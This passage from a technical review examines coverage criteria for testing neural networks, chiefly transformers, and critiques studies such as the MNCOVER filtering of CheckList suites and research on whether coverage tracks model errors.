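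Their example uses a single unit. Two tests that produce activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. If the tester adds two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, the variance falls to 62.5:

(100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5

The larger suite includes everything in the smaller one and might reveal an extra fault, yet it scores lower. This would happen often. If a suite has n tests with variance σ², a new activation lowers the variance whenever its distance from the average is less than:

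σ × √((n + 1) / n)

Ren and colleagues print this limit with the fraction upside down. For a large suite, the limit is about one standard deviation. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, roughly two thirds of typical tests fall within it.

Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, so they updated the score only when a new input raised it. This makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' example, if the tests with +10 and −10 came first, the score would reach 100 and the tests with +5 and −5 would not change it. If the tests with +5 and −5 came first, they would raise the score from 0 to 25, and the tests with +10 and −10 would then raise it to 62.5.

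Kim and colleagues measured the effect of input order by feeding the same test images to three image classifiers in 20 random orders. The lowest NLC score was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and between 7.46% and 10.42% below it on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An error of that size would not change a comparison between two suites whose scores differ tenfold. But a developer who adds a few tests and sees NLC rise by 5% could not tell whether the tests or the order had caused it.

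NLC can also fall when tests produce new combinations of activations, although Yuan and colleagues designed it to account for how units vary together. Suppose two tests give a pair of units activations of (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9). NLC is 0.16. Adding tests with (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) completes the four combinations of high and low, but the covariance between the units falls to zero and NLC falls to 0.08. Under the rule that scores can only rise, neither new test would add to the score. KMNC would not rise either, because the new tests reach no new bins.

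Kim and colleagues attribute part of the problem to summing absolute covariances, which discards most of the information about how units are related. They describe two layers of three units each that get the same NLC, even though unit 2 varies with both of the others in the first layer and only units 1 and 3 vary together in the second. They suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which reflects the volume the outputs spread over. It would be 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second.

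They acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and would leave the other problems unsolved. It would also be useless for small suites, because it is always zero when a suite has no more tests than the layer has units. For example, a layer of 768 units would score zero on any suite of 768 tests or fewer.

NLC has no maximum, so its scores are hard to interpret. When Yuan and colleagues added the ordinary test images to the training images, NLC rose by between 0.61 and 20,327.5, depending on the network and dataset. A tester cannot tell from either number whether the suite is nearly complete or barely started. Yuan and colleagues answer that developers should make NLC as high as possible rather than aim for a percentage. Kim and colleagues accept that this could work for programs that generate tests automatically, apart from the problem of falling scores, but think it is of little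 use to a developer who needs to know when to stop testing.

Adding up the layers is also a problem because the last one can dominate the total. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it supplied over 89% of the total for every network and dataset, so changes in the other layers hardly affected the score. They recommend reporting each layer separately, much as programmers look at code coverage file by file.

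Kim and colleagues think a continuous measure, such as volume, might guarantee monotonicity and order independence. They warn that it could be hard to compute and might not translate into an intuitive percentage. For now, testers have to choose between scores that depend on arbitrary cut-offs and a score that can fall as the suite improves. Cut-offs are the smaller problem when deciding when to stop testing, because a tester can fix them in advance and use the same ones for every suite.

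### Connections as items

A team including two of NLC's designers proposed causality-aware coverage in 2023. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the network's design already shows which units feed into which, and the criterion counts how many of those connections a tester could rediscover from the activations alone.

When a connection runs from unit x to unit y in the next layer, other units that feed into y may rise and fall with x, making x seem more influential than it is. The procedure therefore scales those units down in proportion to how strongly they vary with x. A unit that accounts for 30% of the total covariance with x has its value multiplied by 0.7. The procedure then recalculates y and tests statistically whether y still depends on x. If so, the suite has recovered the connection. Coverage is the fraction of real connections that the suite recovers.

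This score has a known maximum of 100%, but Ren and colleagues' 5,000 texts recovered only 1.7% to 2.7% of the connections in three transformers, measured on three layers of each to save time. The procedure also does not guarantee monotonicity, because the statistical test uses the whole suite at once, and a connection detected with 1,000 texts can fail the test when another 1,000 are added.

### Which values count as units in a transformer

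The definitions so far depend on what counts as a unit, and researchers did not fully agree on this even for image classifiers. Pei and colleagues counted 94,059 units in ResNet50, while Yuan and colleagues counted 27,560 in a ResNet50 trained on the same dataset.

Transformers leave more room for disagreement about what counts as a neuron because each layer computes many intermediate values. In each layer, Ren and colleagues count the combined output of the attention heads, both before and after the layer mixes it into a single vector, and the hidden units and final output of the feed-forward network that follows. In BERT-base, this gives 768 + 768 + 3,072 + 768 = 5,376 units per layer, or 64,512 over 12 layers.

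Sekhon and colleagues' count for the same model is about 3.6 million, because they treat each position in the text separately and include the attention weights, while Ren and colleagues do neither. Coverage scores from the two studies therefore measure different things, even when both use bins on BERT.

Both choices have drawbacks. A change in attention from "poor" to "not" can affect Sekhon and colleagues' count directly, but it can affect Ren and colleagues' count only through its effect on later outputs. However, counting positions separately can make a trivial edit count as new coverage. Adding "Honestly," to the start of a review shifts every later word and so changes the values at nearly every position. Sekhon and colleagues' mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER) limits the count to words and word pairs that matter to the task.

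Ren and colleagues also leave out the queries, keys and values because they consider these steps in calculating attention, not units in their own right. They suggest that future criteria should include them, since they may carry more information about errors. Their experiments do not compare the two definitions, so it is unclear how much the choice affects the results.

### From many tokens to one number

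If a coverage criterion does not count token positions separately, it must combine a unit's activations, one for each token in the text. Ren and colleagues average them over all input tokens. They borrow the idea from image networks, where researchers often average a unit's output over all parts of a picture, and argue that averaging reduces noise and works for any type of transformer.

Averaging a unit's activations over a sentence can hide the response that a behavioural test is meant to provoke. Suppose a unit responds strongly to negation, and its activations over the five words of "The food is not poor" are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, so with a threshold of 0.5 the sentence does not cover the unit. In a longer sentence, the single high value would raise the average even less.

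Taking the highest value instead would give 0.9 and cover the unit. But each extra token is another chance to exceed the threshold, so a tester could raise coverage by writing longer texts. A third option, for a classifier like BERT, is to read only the position that the output layer uses to choose a label. This would miss any activity elsewhere that did not reach that position.

For models that generate text, the tester must also decide whether to include the answer's tokens. Including them makes the score depend partly on the answer's length. Ren and colleagues identify the choice of tokens and layers as a question for future work. Any coverage score for a language model is best treated as specific to the pooling rule used to compute it.

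### What it costs on larger models

Running the tests takes the same amount of computation for every criterion, but the criteria differ in what they store and calculate afterwards. NC needs one yes-or-no value per unit. KMNC needs k such values per unit, plus the unit's lowest and highest training values. NLC needs a covariance for every pair of units in a layer, so its storage grows with the square of the layer's width.

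The table applies Ren and colleagues' storage formulas to their definition of a unit, for BERT-base and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama. The last row is for combinatorial coverage, which requires tests to produce every on-off combination within groups of units in a layer, here groups of three.

| Criterion | Values to store, BERT-base | Values to store, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 64,512 | 745,472 |
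| KMNC, 100 bins | 6.6 million | 76 million |
| NLC | 134 million | 5.5 billion |
| Combinatorial, groups of three | 485 billion | 66 trillion |

Llama 7B has about 64 times as many parameters as BERT-base but only 12 times as many units, so NC scales well. NLC's storage grows about 41-fold, to about 22 gigabytes for Llama at four bytes per value, which is large but feasible. Combinatorial coverage is infeasible for either model, and Ren and colleagues rule out path coverage, which counts routes through several layers, for the same reason.

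Ren and colleagues also drop the criterion based on MC/DC, because it has to compare every pair of tests. By their formula, 5,000 tests on BERT-base would take about 10¹⁷ steps. Two other criteria depend on tracing each output back through the network to the units responsible, which they consider impractical for testing.

Their case against top-k coverage is weaker. They estimate its storage from every possible combination of top-ranked units, but a suite of 5,000 tests can produce at most 5,000 combinations per layer. A tester who only wants to know which units have ever ranked in the top k needs no more storage than for NC. Sorting takes extra time, though probably less than calculating NLC.

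Much of the computing time in practice comes from how researchers write the code. Yuan and colleagues found that most published implementations processed units one by one and spent over 80% of testing time calculating coverage. Rewriting the calculations as operations on whole matrices, which graphics processors handle well, made them more than 100 times faster.

Even the criteria that need little computation take noticeable time on models that generate text. Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide a program that generated 10,000 test inputs. With NC, they report about 97 seconds on classification tasks and 2,146 seconds on translation and summarisation, where the models were larger and the outputs longer. Combining NC with boundary and strong-activation coverage increased these times to about 265 and 7,702 seconds. For much larger models, they propose measuring only a representative subset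 of the internal values, but the number of possible subsets grows exponentially and nobody has yet established which ones would be enough.

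## Using mask neuron coverage to filter CheckList tests

Sekhon and colleagues use a model's activations to find redundant test cases. They illustrate this with four sentences: "I liked the cabin crew", "We like this food", "I liked this aircraft" and "The customer service was exceptional". In the example, the first three produce the same attention activity, so a tester who has run the first could skip the second and third but should still run the fourth.

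"White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage" uses two coverage measures to filter CheckList suites. COVER counts activity for every word and every pair of words in a text. Mask neuron coverage (MNCOVER) counts only the words and pairs that matter to the model's task.

### Bins for words and word pairs

COVER applies the bins of k-multisection neuron coverage to both word-level units (the entries in each position's vector) and attention-level units (the attention weights). The score combines the two:

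COVER = (W + λA) / (W_all + λA_all)

W is the number of word-level bins that at least one test has reached, and A is the same count for attention-level bins. W_all and A_all are the total numbers of bins of each kind. λ is the weight given to attention-level bins, so at λ = 0 only word-level bins affect the score.

QData's *MNCOVER* (2022), the code released with the paper, uses ten bins per unit. BERT-base then has about 36.4 million bins, 65% of them for attention weights. Most of CheckList's sentences are short. A ten-token sentence fills only 10 of the 128 positions, so it has 99,840 word-level units and 14,400 attention weights. Leaving aside the empty positions, it can cover at most 114,240 bins, or 0.3% of the total. A suite of short sentences will therefore have a low score however varied it is. Word-level units also account for 87% of the bins such a sentence can cover, so at λ =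 1 attention has much less influence on the filter than one would expect from its 65% share of all bins.

### Learning which words matter

Sekhon and colleagues use two masks, which are lists of ones and zeros, to limit what counts towards coverage. They do this because BERT has millions of units to track, and many are almost irrelevant to any one task. The word mask has an entry for each word in the vocabulary, and the interaction mask has an entry for each pair of words. A one means that the word or pair counts. The masks are global, so a word has the same importance in every sentence.

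To learn the masks, they insert an extra layer between the model's word vectors and the rest of the network. This layer first adds some information to each word's vector from the words that the interaction mask links it to. It then multiplies the result by the word's own mask entry, so a word whose entry is zero reaches the rest of the model as a vector of zeros. They train only this layer and keep the original model frozen.

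During training, each mask entry is a probability of being one. The training loss, which the layer learns to make as small as possible, has four parts:

loss = change in predictions + β₁ × linked pairs + β₂ × word prior + β₃ × pair prior

The first part of the loss is large when the model's answer with the masks differs from its original answer. The second increases as the interaction mask links more pairs. The two priors measure how far the probabilities in each mask are from one half. All three β settings are 0.001, so keeping the original answers matters most.

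The priors pull probabilities towards one half, and only the interaction mask has a penalty that pushes its entries towards zero. A word that does not affect any prediction should therefore end up with a probability near one half, meaning the mask keeps it about half the time. Sekhon and colleagues do not report how many words or pairs their masks removed, but they do report that adding the extra layer left the models' predictions unchanged for 97.4% to 99.8% of test examples. The masks evidently kept the information behind those predictions, but a mask that kept every word could also pass this check.

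The masks can also reflect the model's mistakes, because training compares the masked model with its own earlier predictions, not with the correct labels. Suppose a model wrongly ignores the phrase "used to" and so classifies "I used to hate this airline" as a complaint. Blanking out "used" would not change the model's answer, so training would probably not mark the word as important. MNCOVER might then leave out activity connected with the fault a tester wants to find.

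With the masks in place, the second score is:

MNCOVER = (W_masked + λA_masked) / (W_all + λA_all)

The numerator counts only bins for important words and pairs, but the denominator counts all bins. MNCOVER therefore cannot reach 100% if the masks exclude anything, and its maximum depends on how much they exclude. This makes the score harder to interpret but is not a problem for filtering, which depends only on whether the score has risen.

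### How the filter works

The filter goes through a suite one case at a time. It keeps each case that raises the coverage of the cases kept so far by more than a chosen threshold, and discards the rest.

Suppose a model has eight units with ten bins each, for a total of 80 bins. The first case, "I liked the food", reaches one bin in every unit, so coverage is 8/80, or 10%. The second case, "I liked this food", reaches the same bins in seven units and a new one in the eighth, which raises coverage to 9/80, or 11.25%. A filter with a threshold of zero keeps the second case, but one with a threshold of two percentage points drops it. If the new bin belongs to the word "this" and the mask marks "this" as unimportant, MNCOVER does not rise, and the filter drops the case at any threshold.

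As with other coverage criteria, the order of the cases affects which ones survive.

The filter also saves less work than it seems to. A tester has to run the model on all 1,500 cases to measure their coverage, and that same run produces the model's answers. CheckList's templates supply the correct labels, so the tester could count the failures in the full suite with almost no extra work. Filtering is more useful when a person has to label each case or read each failure, or when the tester wants a shorter suite to run on later versions of the model. That last use assumes that the same cases will be redundant for the later versions.

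### Failure rates after filtering

The main experiment used BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, both fine-tuned on SST-2, and 23 of CheckList's sentiment tests. Sekhon and colleagues took 1,500 cases for each test, measured the failure rate, filtered the cases and measured it again. They did this at ten thresholds and reported the highest and the mean of the ten failure rates. The table shows the averages over the 23 tests, with changes in failure rate in percentage points.

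| | BERT, COVER | BERT, MNCOVER | RoBERTa, COVER | RoBERTa, MNCOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in suite size | 62.99% | 63.57% | 63.01% | 62.95% |
| Change in failure rate, best threshold | +13.51 | +13.78 | +6.68 | +7.29 |
| Change in failure rate, mean of ten thresholds | +1.10 | +1.55 | −1.10 | −1.85 |

The paper's main text reports average improvements of 13.78 points for BERT and 7.29 for RoBERTa, but these figures use the best threshold for each test, which varies. A tester can identify that threshold only by looking at the failures the filter is supposed to help find. A tester who picked one of the ten thresholds at random would on average have gained 1.55 points with BERT and lost 1.85 with RoBERTa.

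The small gain for BERT comes from three tests. The mean failure rate rose in 13 of the 23 tests and fell in the other 10. It rose by 16.88 points for sentences about opinions that have changed over time, 12.36 for tweets with an added negative phrase and 11.73 for changed names. The mean change over the remaining 20 tests was −0.27 points. For RoBERTa, the mean failure rate fell in 16 of the 23 tests.

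The masks made little difference. At the best threshold, MNCOVER beat COVER by 0.27 points for BERT and 0.61 for RoBERTa. Averaged over ten thresholds, MNCOVER was 0.45 points better for BERT and 0.75 worse for RoBERTa. A tester trying this kind of filter could reasonably start with COVER and skip training masks.

The reported sizes and the best failure rates cannot come from the same filtered suites. BERT failed 5.14% of the cases with changed names, which is 77 cases if the suite had the full 1,500. After filtering, the highest failure rate was 100%, and the reported reduction in size was 62.84%. That reduction would leave about 557 cases, of which at most 77 could be failures. The 100% must come from a much stricter threshold that left at most 77 cases, and perhaps only one or two. The abstract therefore combines results from different settings when it describes a suite that is over 60%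 smaller and better at finding errors.

The reductions are also surprisingly similar for the two models. COVER shrank 16 of the 23 suites by the same percentage for BERT and RoBERTa, to two decimal places, and the other seven differed by at most 0.2 points. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to produce such similar reductions if these depended mainly on their activations. Something else, such as how the thresholds were set, may have largely determined how many cases the filter kept, but Sekhon and colleagues do not discuss this.

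### The missing comparison with random subsets

For this experiment, Sekhon and colleagues report comparisons of the filtered suites only with the full suites and with each other. To know whether coverage helps, a tester would also need to compare each filtered suite with a random subset of the full suite of the same size.

Simple probability is a partial substitute. A random subset has, on average, the same failure rate as the full suite, so its expected change is zero. The mean changes of +1.55 and −1.85 points fall on either side of zero.

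Picking the best of ten results would make random subsets look good too. Suppose a model fails 10% of a 1,500-case suite, and a tester draws ten random subsets of 50 cases. The highest of their ten failure rates will be about 17% on average, an apparent gain of seven points without using the model's internals. Smaller subsets vary more and produce bigger apparent gains. This comparison is rough because the ten thresholds produced overlapping subsets of different sizes, but it shows that an average gain of 7.29 or even 13.78 points at the best threshold is weak evidence that filtering by coverage helps.

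### Keeping failures and raising the failure rate

A filter can raise a test suite's failure rate while removing most of the cases the model fails. Suppose a model fails 150 of 1,500 cases, or 10%. After a filter cuts the suite to 540 cases, the model fails about 65, or 12%. The filter has removed about 85 of the 150 failures. A random subset of 540 cases would keep 54 failures on average, so the filter keeps only about 11 more than random selection would.

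The share of failures that survives depends on both the size of the cut and the change in the rate:

share kept = (1 − cut) × new failure rate / old failure rate

In the example, this is 0.36 × 12/10, or 43%. If filtering removes 63% of a test's cases, the failure rate would have to rise 2.7-fold for every failure to remain. That is impossible if the model already fails more than 37% of the cases, because the new rate would exceed 100%. BERT failed more than 37% of cases on seven of the 23 tests.

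Sekhon and colleagues write that filtering retains failing tests and that MNCOVER "can select more failure cases" for BERT. A filtered suite is a subset of the original, so it can contain a higher proportion of failures but not a larger number. Sekhon and colleagues do not report how many failures remained after filtering.

Filtering out failing tests does not always matter. In the earlier example with 200 sentences about liking things, 50 of the 62 failures contained the phrase "can't say I". A suite that kept one of those 50 would still reveal the fault, although a tester could not tell from a single sentence that the phrase was to blame. The most useful measure of a filter would be the number of distinct faults that the remaining tests reveal, compared with the number revealed by random subsets of equal size. Counting the faults would require grouping failures by cause, which is fairly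 easy with templates because researchers can sort the failures by slot.

In the experiment on duplicate questions, the filter removed every failing case from one test. The experiment used BERT and nine CheckList tests with 200 cases each. The average reduction was 88.86%, and the failure rate changed by +6.15 points at the best threshold and −0.33 on average. The test that lost its failures changes the same place name in both questions, and the model failed 10 of the 200 original cases (5%). No failures remained at any of the ten thresholds, so a tester who saw only the filtered suite would have concluded that the model passed. With a reported cut of 96.6%, about seven cases remained, and a random choice of seven would have missed all the failures roughly 70% of the time. The failures probably disappeared because the suite became too small, and selecting cases by coverage did not prevent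 this.

Filtering also makes it harder to compare models, which is the main use of a failure rate in CheckList. If a tester filters the suite separately for BERT and RoBERTa, each model gets different sentences. A fair comparison requires the same subset for both, and the tester then has to decide which model's activations to use to select it.

### Reaching the same coverage with fewer cases

In a second experiment, this time with RoBERTa, Sekhon and colleagues applied CheckList's changes to training sentences and recorded how fast coverage grew with and without the filter. According to the text, the filter reduced the number of cases by 71.17% with a threshold of zero and by only 2.83% with the highest threshold. The graph's caption instead gives reductions of 28.83% and 97.17%, which are those figures subtracted from 100. A higher threshold should remove more cases, so the caption must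 be right.

The text and the graph also give different thresholds. The text lists 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, while the graph's legend has zero and four values that are each exactly 100 times smaller. The numbers in the text are probably percentages. If so, the strictest threshold requires a case to add 0.1% of all bins, or about 36,000 in BERT-base, which is nearly a third of what a ten-token sentence can cover.

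With a threshold of zero, the filter drops only cases that add no coverage, so the filtered suite always reaches the same coverage as the full one. The share of cases it dropped, just 29%, is more informative. The other 71% each reached at least one new bin, even though they came from small edits such as changing a number or adding a typo. There are so many bins that reaching a new one is a very weak sign that a case is worth keeping. A higher threshold removes more near copies, but it also discards cases that each add a little coverage and might together have added a lot.

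### Comparing benchmarks

The third experiment compared whole test sets by coverage. Dynabench is a benchmark project in which people write examples with a model in the loop. Its three rounds of inference questions, which are about whether one statement follows from another, get progressively harder. Sekhon and colleagues measured MNCOVER on RoBERTa-large with 1,000 examples from each round.

| Test set | MNCOVER |
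|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.175 |
| Round 2 | 0.179 |
| Round 3 | 0.181 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 0.182 |
| All three rounds | 0.185 |

They interpret the rise from 0.175 to 0.185 as evidence that the later rounds provide new kinds of input. But adding test cases can never lower this type of coverage, and another 1,000 questions from round 1 would probably have raised it too. The experiment needed that comparison to show that the later rounds added more than extra round 1 questions would have.

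The scores for the separate rounds avoid this problem, since each set has the same number of examples. They rise with difficulty, but only by 0.006 from the first round to the third. A small difference in text length could have the same effect, because longer texts fill more positions.

The low scores are also ambiguous. Sekhon and colleagues suggest that much of the large model may remain unexplored, but the formula must account for some of the missing coverage, because MNCOVER excludes masked words from its count of covered bins while including them in the total.

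### Choosing extra training data

The last experiment did include a random comparison. Sekhon and colleagues tried to improve BERT by adding edited copies of training sentences to its training data. They had 16 kinds of edit, including synonyms, typing errors and changed names. A search program applied two edits to a sentence and kept the result if it raised MNCOVER and stayed similar to the original. When a pair of edits succeeded, the program queued it to try again. The table gives the accuracy on test data after retraining.

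| Extra training data | SST-2 | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.22 | 90.91 |
| Random selection | 90.45 | 90.96 |
| Selection by MNCOVER | 90.41 | 91.03 |

Both methods added 6,541 examples for SST-2 and 14,005 for QQP. Random selection was 0.04 points better on SST-2, and MNCOVER was 0.07 points better on QQP. If the SST-2 figures refer to the benchmark's 872 development sentences, one sentence is worth 0.11 points, which is more than the difference between the two methods. The paper gives no margin of error for either dataset. Adding edited sentences may have helped slightly, but there is no sign that choosing them by coverage helped more than choosing them at random.

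### Selecting tests by internal activity since 2022

Nobody appears to have replicated the filtering experiment. As of January 2025, nobody had forked QData's GitHub repository, and its owners had last changed it in May 2022, eight days after creating it. Ren and colleagues' 2026 study is the broadest test of coverage on transformers. They believed it was the first to try traditional coverage criteria on these models, and wrote that earlier work on language tasks had tested only recurrent networks, an older design. They suggested that coverage could help choose which examples to label when money is short, but did not test this.

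Several groups have used other internal measurements to choose test cases, and most compared their choices with random selection, which the filtering experiment did not do. *LeCov* (Xie, Song et al., 2024) proposed nine coverage criteria for models that generate text. Four summarise each attention head's output by a statistic, such as its mean or variance, and count the bins that the statistic reaches. Three count highly active neurons over the course of an answer, and two use the model's uncertainty about its output. Xie and colleagues ranked test cases by coverage and selected the top 5%, 10% or 15%.

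The results were mixed. For the model Vicuna on a set of factual questions, the best neuron criterion had an average error of 0.48 (lower is better), compared with about 0.56 for random selection. The attention criteria scored between 0.55 and 0.60, no better than random, and one uncertainty criterion was clearly worse at about 0.67. Other criteria did best on other models and datasets, so, as with the ten thresholds, a tester cannot know the best choice in advance. Ranking also differs from removing repetition, because two near copies that each cover many bins will both rank highly, whereas a filter would probably drop one.

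Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*. They used 17 fine-tuned models that classify computer code, for example as vulnerable or safe, and asked which 200 cases a human expert should check first. They repeated each experiment 30 times and included simple random sampling. Four of their selection measures use only the model's output probabilities, such as its confidence in its answer. The other three use activations to measure how unusual a case is. One of these divides the case's distance to the nearest training example with the predicted label by its distance to the nearest example with a different label.

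Measures of output uncertainty were effective for finding failures early, while activation-based measures were more reliable for estimating overall accuracy. The ranking of the measures varied a lot between tasks and models. Asgari and colleagues left out attention-based measures because researchers would first have to decide which layers and heads to use and how to combine them. They did not test MNCOVER, but their results suggest that a tester who wants to find failures quickly should try the model's confidence before measures of its internal behaviour.

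They also used a technique from survey statistics that corrects the distortion a filter introduces. The tester gives every case a known chance of selection, with higher chances for suspicious ones, and then divides each observed failure by that chance:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (1 / chance of selection), summed over the failures found

Suppose 300 of 1,500 cases look suspicious. The tester checks a random half of them and a random 5% of the other 1,200, or 150 + 60 = 210 cases. If 60 of the suspicious cases and 6 of the others fail, the raw failure rate is 66/210, or 31%. Dividing each failure count by its sampling rate gives a corrected estimate of (60/0.5 + 6/0.05) / 1,500, or 16%. The tester has found many failures and still has an unbiased estimate for the whole suite. A coverage filter rules out this correction because the cases it drops had no chance of selection.

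Hidden-layer activations have worked better for preserving a benchmark's results than for finding failures. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aimed to rank many models using only a few questions. The researchers took the final layer's activations from ten models, converted them into a common form, grouped similar questions and chose one from each group. They then used the ten models' results to estimate how a new model would do on the remaining questions. The table shows how closely the estimated ranking matched the ranking from the full benchmark, where 1 is a perfect match. BBH has 6,511 reasoning questions, and GSM8K has 1,319 school mathematics problems.

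| Questions used | BBH, random | BBH, by activations | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.668 | 0.718 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| 20 | 0.793 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.872 |
| 50 | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.938 |

Choosing questions by activations beat choosing them at random every time, but the advantage on BBH shrank from 0.050 with ten questions to 0.008 with fifty. Some of this advantage may come from the estimation step rather than the choice of questions. A subset that ranks models well can still miss rare faults, because a fault that affects five questions in 6,511 hardly changes a model's rank.

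*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole benchmarks. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that converts a model's activations into a short list of active "features", which ideally correspond to recognisable concepts. A benchmark counts as redundant if a few of its questions activate most of the features that the full set does. Across 17 benchmarks, this redundancy measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how well small random subsets of questions preserved the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, which may explain part of the correlation, although one benchmark with 26,529 questions had relatively low redundancy. According to the paper, redundancy can also be desirable, because repeated questions make a score less variable.

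## Whether neuron coverage tracks errors

Choosing tests by a model's internal activity has given mixed results, so coverage may have little to do with errors. Researchers have tested whether inputs that a model gets wrong raise a suite's coverage more than other inputs do, and whether suites with higher coverage contain more of these inputs than suites of the same size with lower coverage. They have also tested whether a program that searches for inputs that raise coverage finds more errors than one that makes random changes.

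Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others. For example, errors might activate new parts of a network, but if harmless inputs activate just as many, a tester cannot infer the number of errors from a high coverage score.

Most of the experiments use adversarial examples, which are inputs edited slightly to make the model get them wrong. Researchers can make thousands of them automatically, and they know the right answer because the edit doesn't change it. The errors a model makes on adversarial examples may differ from those it makes on ordinary inputs, though, and few studies have looked at the latter.

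### Suite size, novelty and saturation

The simplest experiment is to add adversarial examples to an equal number of ordinary inputs and check whether coverage rises. It nearly always does, but adding almost any inputs raises coverage. In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) found that 5,000 ordinary test pictures gave an image classifier a k-multisection coverage (KMNC) of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial pictures raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary pictures instead raised it slightly more, to 64.50%.

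Keeping the number of inputs equal does not solve the whole problem, because an adversarial example is also an edited input. Changing "medicine" to "medicwne" gives the model a string that was rare or absent in its training data, and this alone could push activations into new bins, whether or not the answer changes. To separate the effect of the error from that of the unfamiliar string, researchers need a comparison set of similarly edited inputs that the model still answers correctly.

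Coverage can also reach its maximum after very few inputs. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Jasmine Sekhon and Cody Fleming (2019) found that two inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage (NC) on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with the threshold at zero. They then found many more errors, but these could not change the score because it was already at 100%. If a study finds no link between coverage and errors under these conditions, the cause may be the threshold rather than the general idea of neuron coverage.

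### Studies of image models

The earliest criticism concerned programs that search for errors and coverage at the same time. In the short paper *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported that adversarial examples are spread throughout the fine divisions that coverage criteria create, while ordinary inputs occupy few of them. A program that looks for adversarial examples will therefore find some almost anywhere. They concluded that the errors found in earlier high-coverage testing probably came from the search for adversarial examples, not from the coverage.

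In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether neuron coverage tracks errors by adding a term to two standard attack programs to increase coverage. The term rewarded images that spread activity more evenly over each layer, so that more neurons would pass the threshold. With eight models, including two that steer a car, they generated 2,095 test suites containing over 200,000 images. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the attack's success, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also went with less natural images in 44 of the 64 results, and with predictions that favoured certain labels in 21.

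Part of the drop in attack success may come from the design, since an attack with two goals will usually do worse at the first than an attack with only that goal. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the objective when generating tests, but they don't conclude that it is useless.

Tests with high coverage might also make better training data. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained image models on tests with different levels of coverage and measured their accuracy under attack. Accuracy did not rise steadily with coverage. Retraining on images from coverage-guided programs protected a model against the same kind of edit, such as blurring, but not against standard attacks, and retraining on standard attacks had the opposite result. The coverage-guided programs also made larger,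 more visible changes to the images. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, had already found a slight negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) between neuron coverage and one common measure of robustness.

Chen and colleagues ran the most careful test of whether suites with higher coverage contain more errors. They used nine pairs of model and dataset, with models that included a speech recogniser and two driving models. For each pair and type of attack, they built 500 suites of the same size, each a random mix of ordinary and adversarial inputs, and calculated the rank correlation between a suite's coverage and its share of adversarial inputs. The table shows the results for suites of 1,000 inputs, across 29 combinations of model, dataset and attack.

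| Correlation with the share of adversarial inputs | KMNC | Strong-activation coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, moderate or stronger (at least 0.4) | 1 | 5 |
| Positive but weak | 6 | 9 |
| Not statistically significant | 9 | 12 |
| Negative | 13 | 3 |

For KMNC, test suites with more errors had lower coverage almost half the time. Strong-activation coverage, which counts units whose activation exceeds their training maximum, tracked errors best of the five criteria based on individual units, but its correlation with errors was usually weak or absent.

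The more favourable results came from surprise coverage. This method measures how unusual each input's activations are compared with those from the training data, divides the range of values into 1,000 sections and counts the sections that a test suite reaches. One version correlated at least moderately with errors for five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and for the digit network the correlation was above 0.9 with every attack.

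That success depended heavily on the upper limit on surprise, which testers can set to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple in a test of traffic signs. When Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs, the digit network's correlations fell from above 0.9 to between −0.23 and 0.08. They found no guidance on how to choose the limit, so a tester could easily pick one that makes the measure useless.

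Chen and colleagues also built suites from ordinary inputs alone, so the errors were the model's own mistakes. None of the 61 correlations was even moderate, and 45 were not significant. This is weaker evidence against coverage than it seems, because random suites contain similar numbers of errors, which leaves little variation for coverage to track. If a model gets 5% of inputs wrong, nearly all random suites of 1,000 will contain between 36 and 64 errors.

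Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, reached a similar conclusion by counting faults. They tested seven criteria on six model-dataset pairs with five test suite sizes, giving 210 results. Significant positive correlations were rare and not consistent for any criterion.

### Errors and harmless noise in transformers

Ren and colleagues repeated several of these experiments on language models in 2026. They used three encoder models, which read a whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), two decoder models, which produce text from left to right (GPT-2 and Llama), and T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The models range from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were translation, summarisation, and classification of news stories, film reviews, question pairs and inferences. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned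 the models with five random seeds and averaged the results.

They measured seven criteria: NC, KMNC, boundary coverage, strong-activation coverage, causality-aware coverage, NLC, and NLC+, a variant of NLC that updates only when its score would rise. They used three thresholds for NC and three bin counts for KMNC, for a total of 11 measurements per model. They did not measure mask neuron coverage.

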